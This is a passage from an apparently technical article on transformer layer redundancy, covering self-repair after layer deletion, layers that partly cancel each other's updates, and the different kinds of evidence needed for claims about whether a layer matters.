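Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, such as copying a name from earlier in the text, and that the first head to do it also removes the signal that triggers the others. If that head were missing, the signal would remain and a later head would respond to it. However, some basic heads, including those that continue repeated passages, don't seem to have such replacements. Deletion also puts a model into states that no real text would produce, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the experiment. It can also exaggerate a layer's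 importance if later layers fail on these unfamiliar states.

Layers also cancel part of one another's output when no layer has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven decoder families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each update tended to point partly against the one before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, which means that the second of two equally long updates cancels about a fifth of the first.

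Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's update and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove much of the correction, making the net change smaller than the missing update. The corrections appear during pretraining and are strongest in the first two-thirds of the stack, so they are better evidence about middle layers than about the last few.

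Truncation removes a model's last layers, so no later layers remain to compensate. Self-repair therefore can't explain why RoBERTa can classify Yelp reviews without its last four layers. Self-repair matters in experiments that skip layers but keep later ones, as most decoder deletions do.

### When either of two layers can go, but not both

Testing layers one at a time can make two layers look dispensable when the model needs at least one of them. Suppose a classifier gives a positive review a margin of −3 without layers 9 and 10, and so labels it negative. In one version of the model, each layer adds 4 to the margin. In another, layer 10 is a backup that adds 4 only if layer 9 has not. In both versions, removing either layer alone leaves a margin of 1 and the correct label, but removing both makes the label wrong.

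| Layers removed | Margin if both layers add 4 | Margin if layer 10 is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | −3 | −3 |

In both versions, removing either layer alone leaves the label correct, and removing both makes it wrong. Accuracy is therefore the same, but the margins differ, because removing one layer lowers the margin only when both were contributing.

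RoBERTa fits this pattern on MNLI, since it can often lose one middle layer but not three in a row. That result doesn't show whether the layers compensate for one another or make separate contributions. McGrath and colleagues likewise say that experiments with several deletions are needed to show whether later layers replace only the lost score or also the features that the missing layer would have supplied.

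### A small update that changes the answer

The scores that researchers use to choose layers for deletion can also understate a layer's importance. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and a layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is

100 / √(100² + 5²) = 0.9988

By this measure, the layer is almost an identity. But if the update lies along the head's unit-length direction d, it raises the unnormalised score by 5, which turns a margin of 3 for the wrong label into a margin of 2 for the right one. (The update is exactly at right angles to the stream only if the original margin comes from the head's constant term. If the margin comes from the stream itself, the cosine similarity is still 0.9987.) Normalisation afterwards would shrink the stream's contribution to the score, but the direction of the update would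 matter just as much.

An update of the same length in a random direction would typically shift the score by only about 0.2 in a model with 768-number vectors. It would almost never change the answer, as the first update does, yet the two look equally unimportant by cosine similarity. The small cosines in Pythia 6.9B suggest that real updates rarely align this closely with one answer, so the example is possible but not typical.

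### Four different claims about a layer

Discussions of redundancy often treat four claims as if they were the same. Each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The layer changes its input very little | The length and direction of its update for all tokens, on varied texts | The small change decides the answer |
| The model doesn't need the layer on this test | Deletion without retraining, with a comparison of individual answers as well as the total score | The model needs it for another test or for reliable confidence |
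| Other layers can replace it | Deletion, then evidence that other layers have taken over its work, either immediately or after retraining | The layer does that work whenever it is present |
| The layer computes nothing | No change in any output, on any kind of text, when a constant vector replaces its update | The model may still rely on the constant |

BERT's layers 3 and 5 barely changed the CLS vector, but the model still depended on them. A model can also do without a layer on one test even though the layer computes something important. For example, GPT-J's late layers made little difference with correct labels but a large difference with swapped labels.

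Showing that a layer is replaceable requires measuring how the rest of the model responds to its removal. An unchanged score after deletion isn't enough, because the layer may have had no effect on the score to begin with. McGrath and colleagues showed replacement by measuring the layer's direct effect before deleting it and the other layers' effects afterwards. Also removing whatever appears to replace the layer would be a further check. Recovery after retraining shows only a weaker kind of replaceability.

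The claim that a layer computes nothing is the hardest to support, because it is false if the layer's update matters on even one kind of text. Deleting the layer is the wrong test because, as Belrose and colleagues point out, later parts of the model may rely on the average of the layer's updates as a constant. Deletion removes that constant, so it can do damage even if the layer adds the same vector to every token. Replacing each update with the layer's average keeps the constant and removes only the part that varies with the text.
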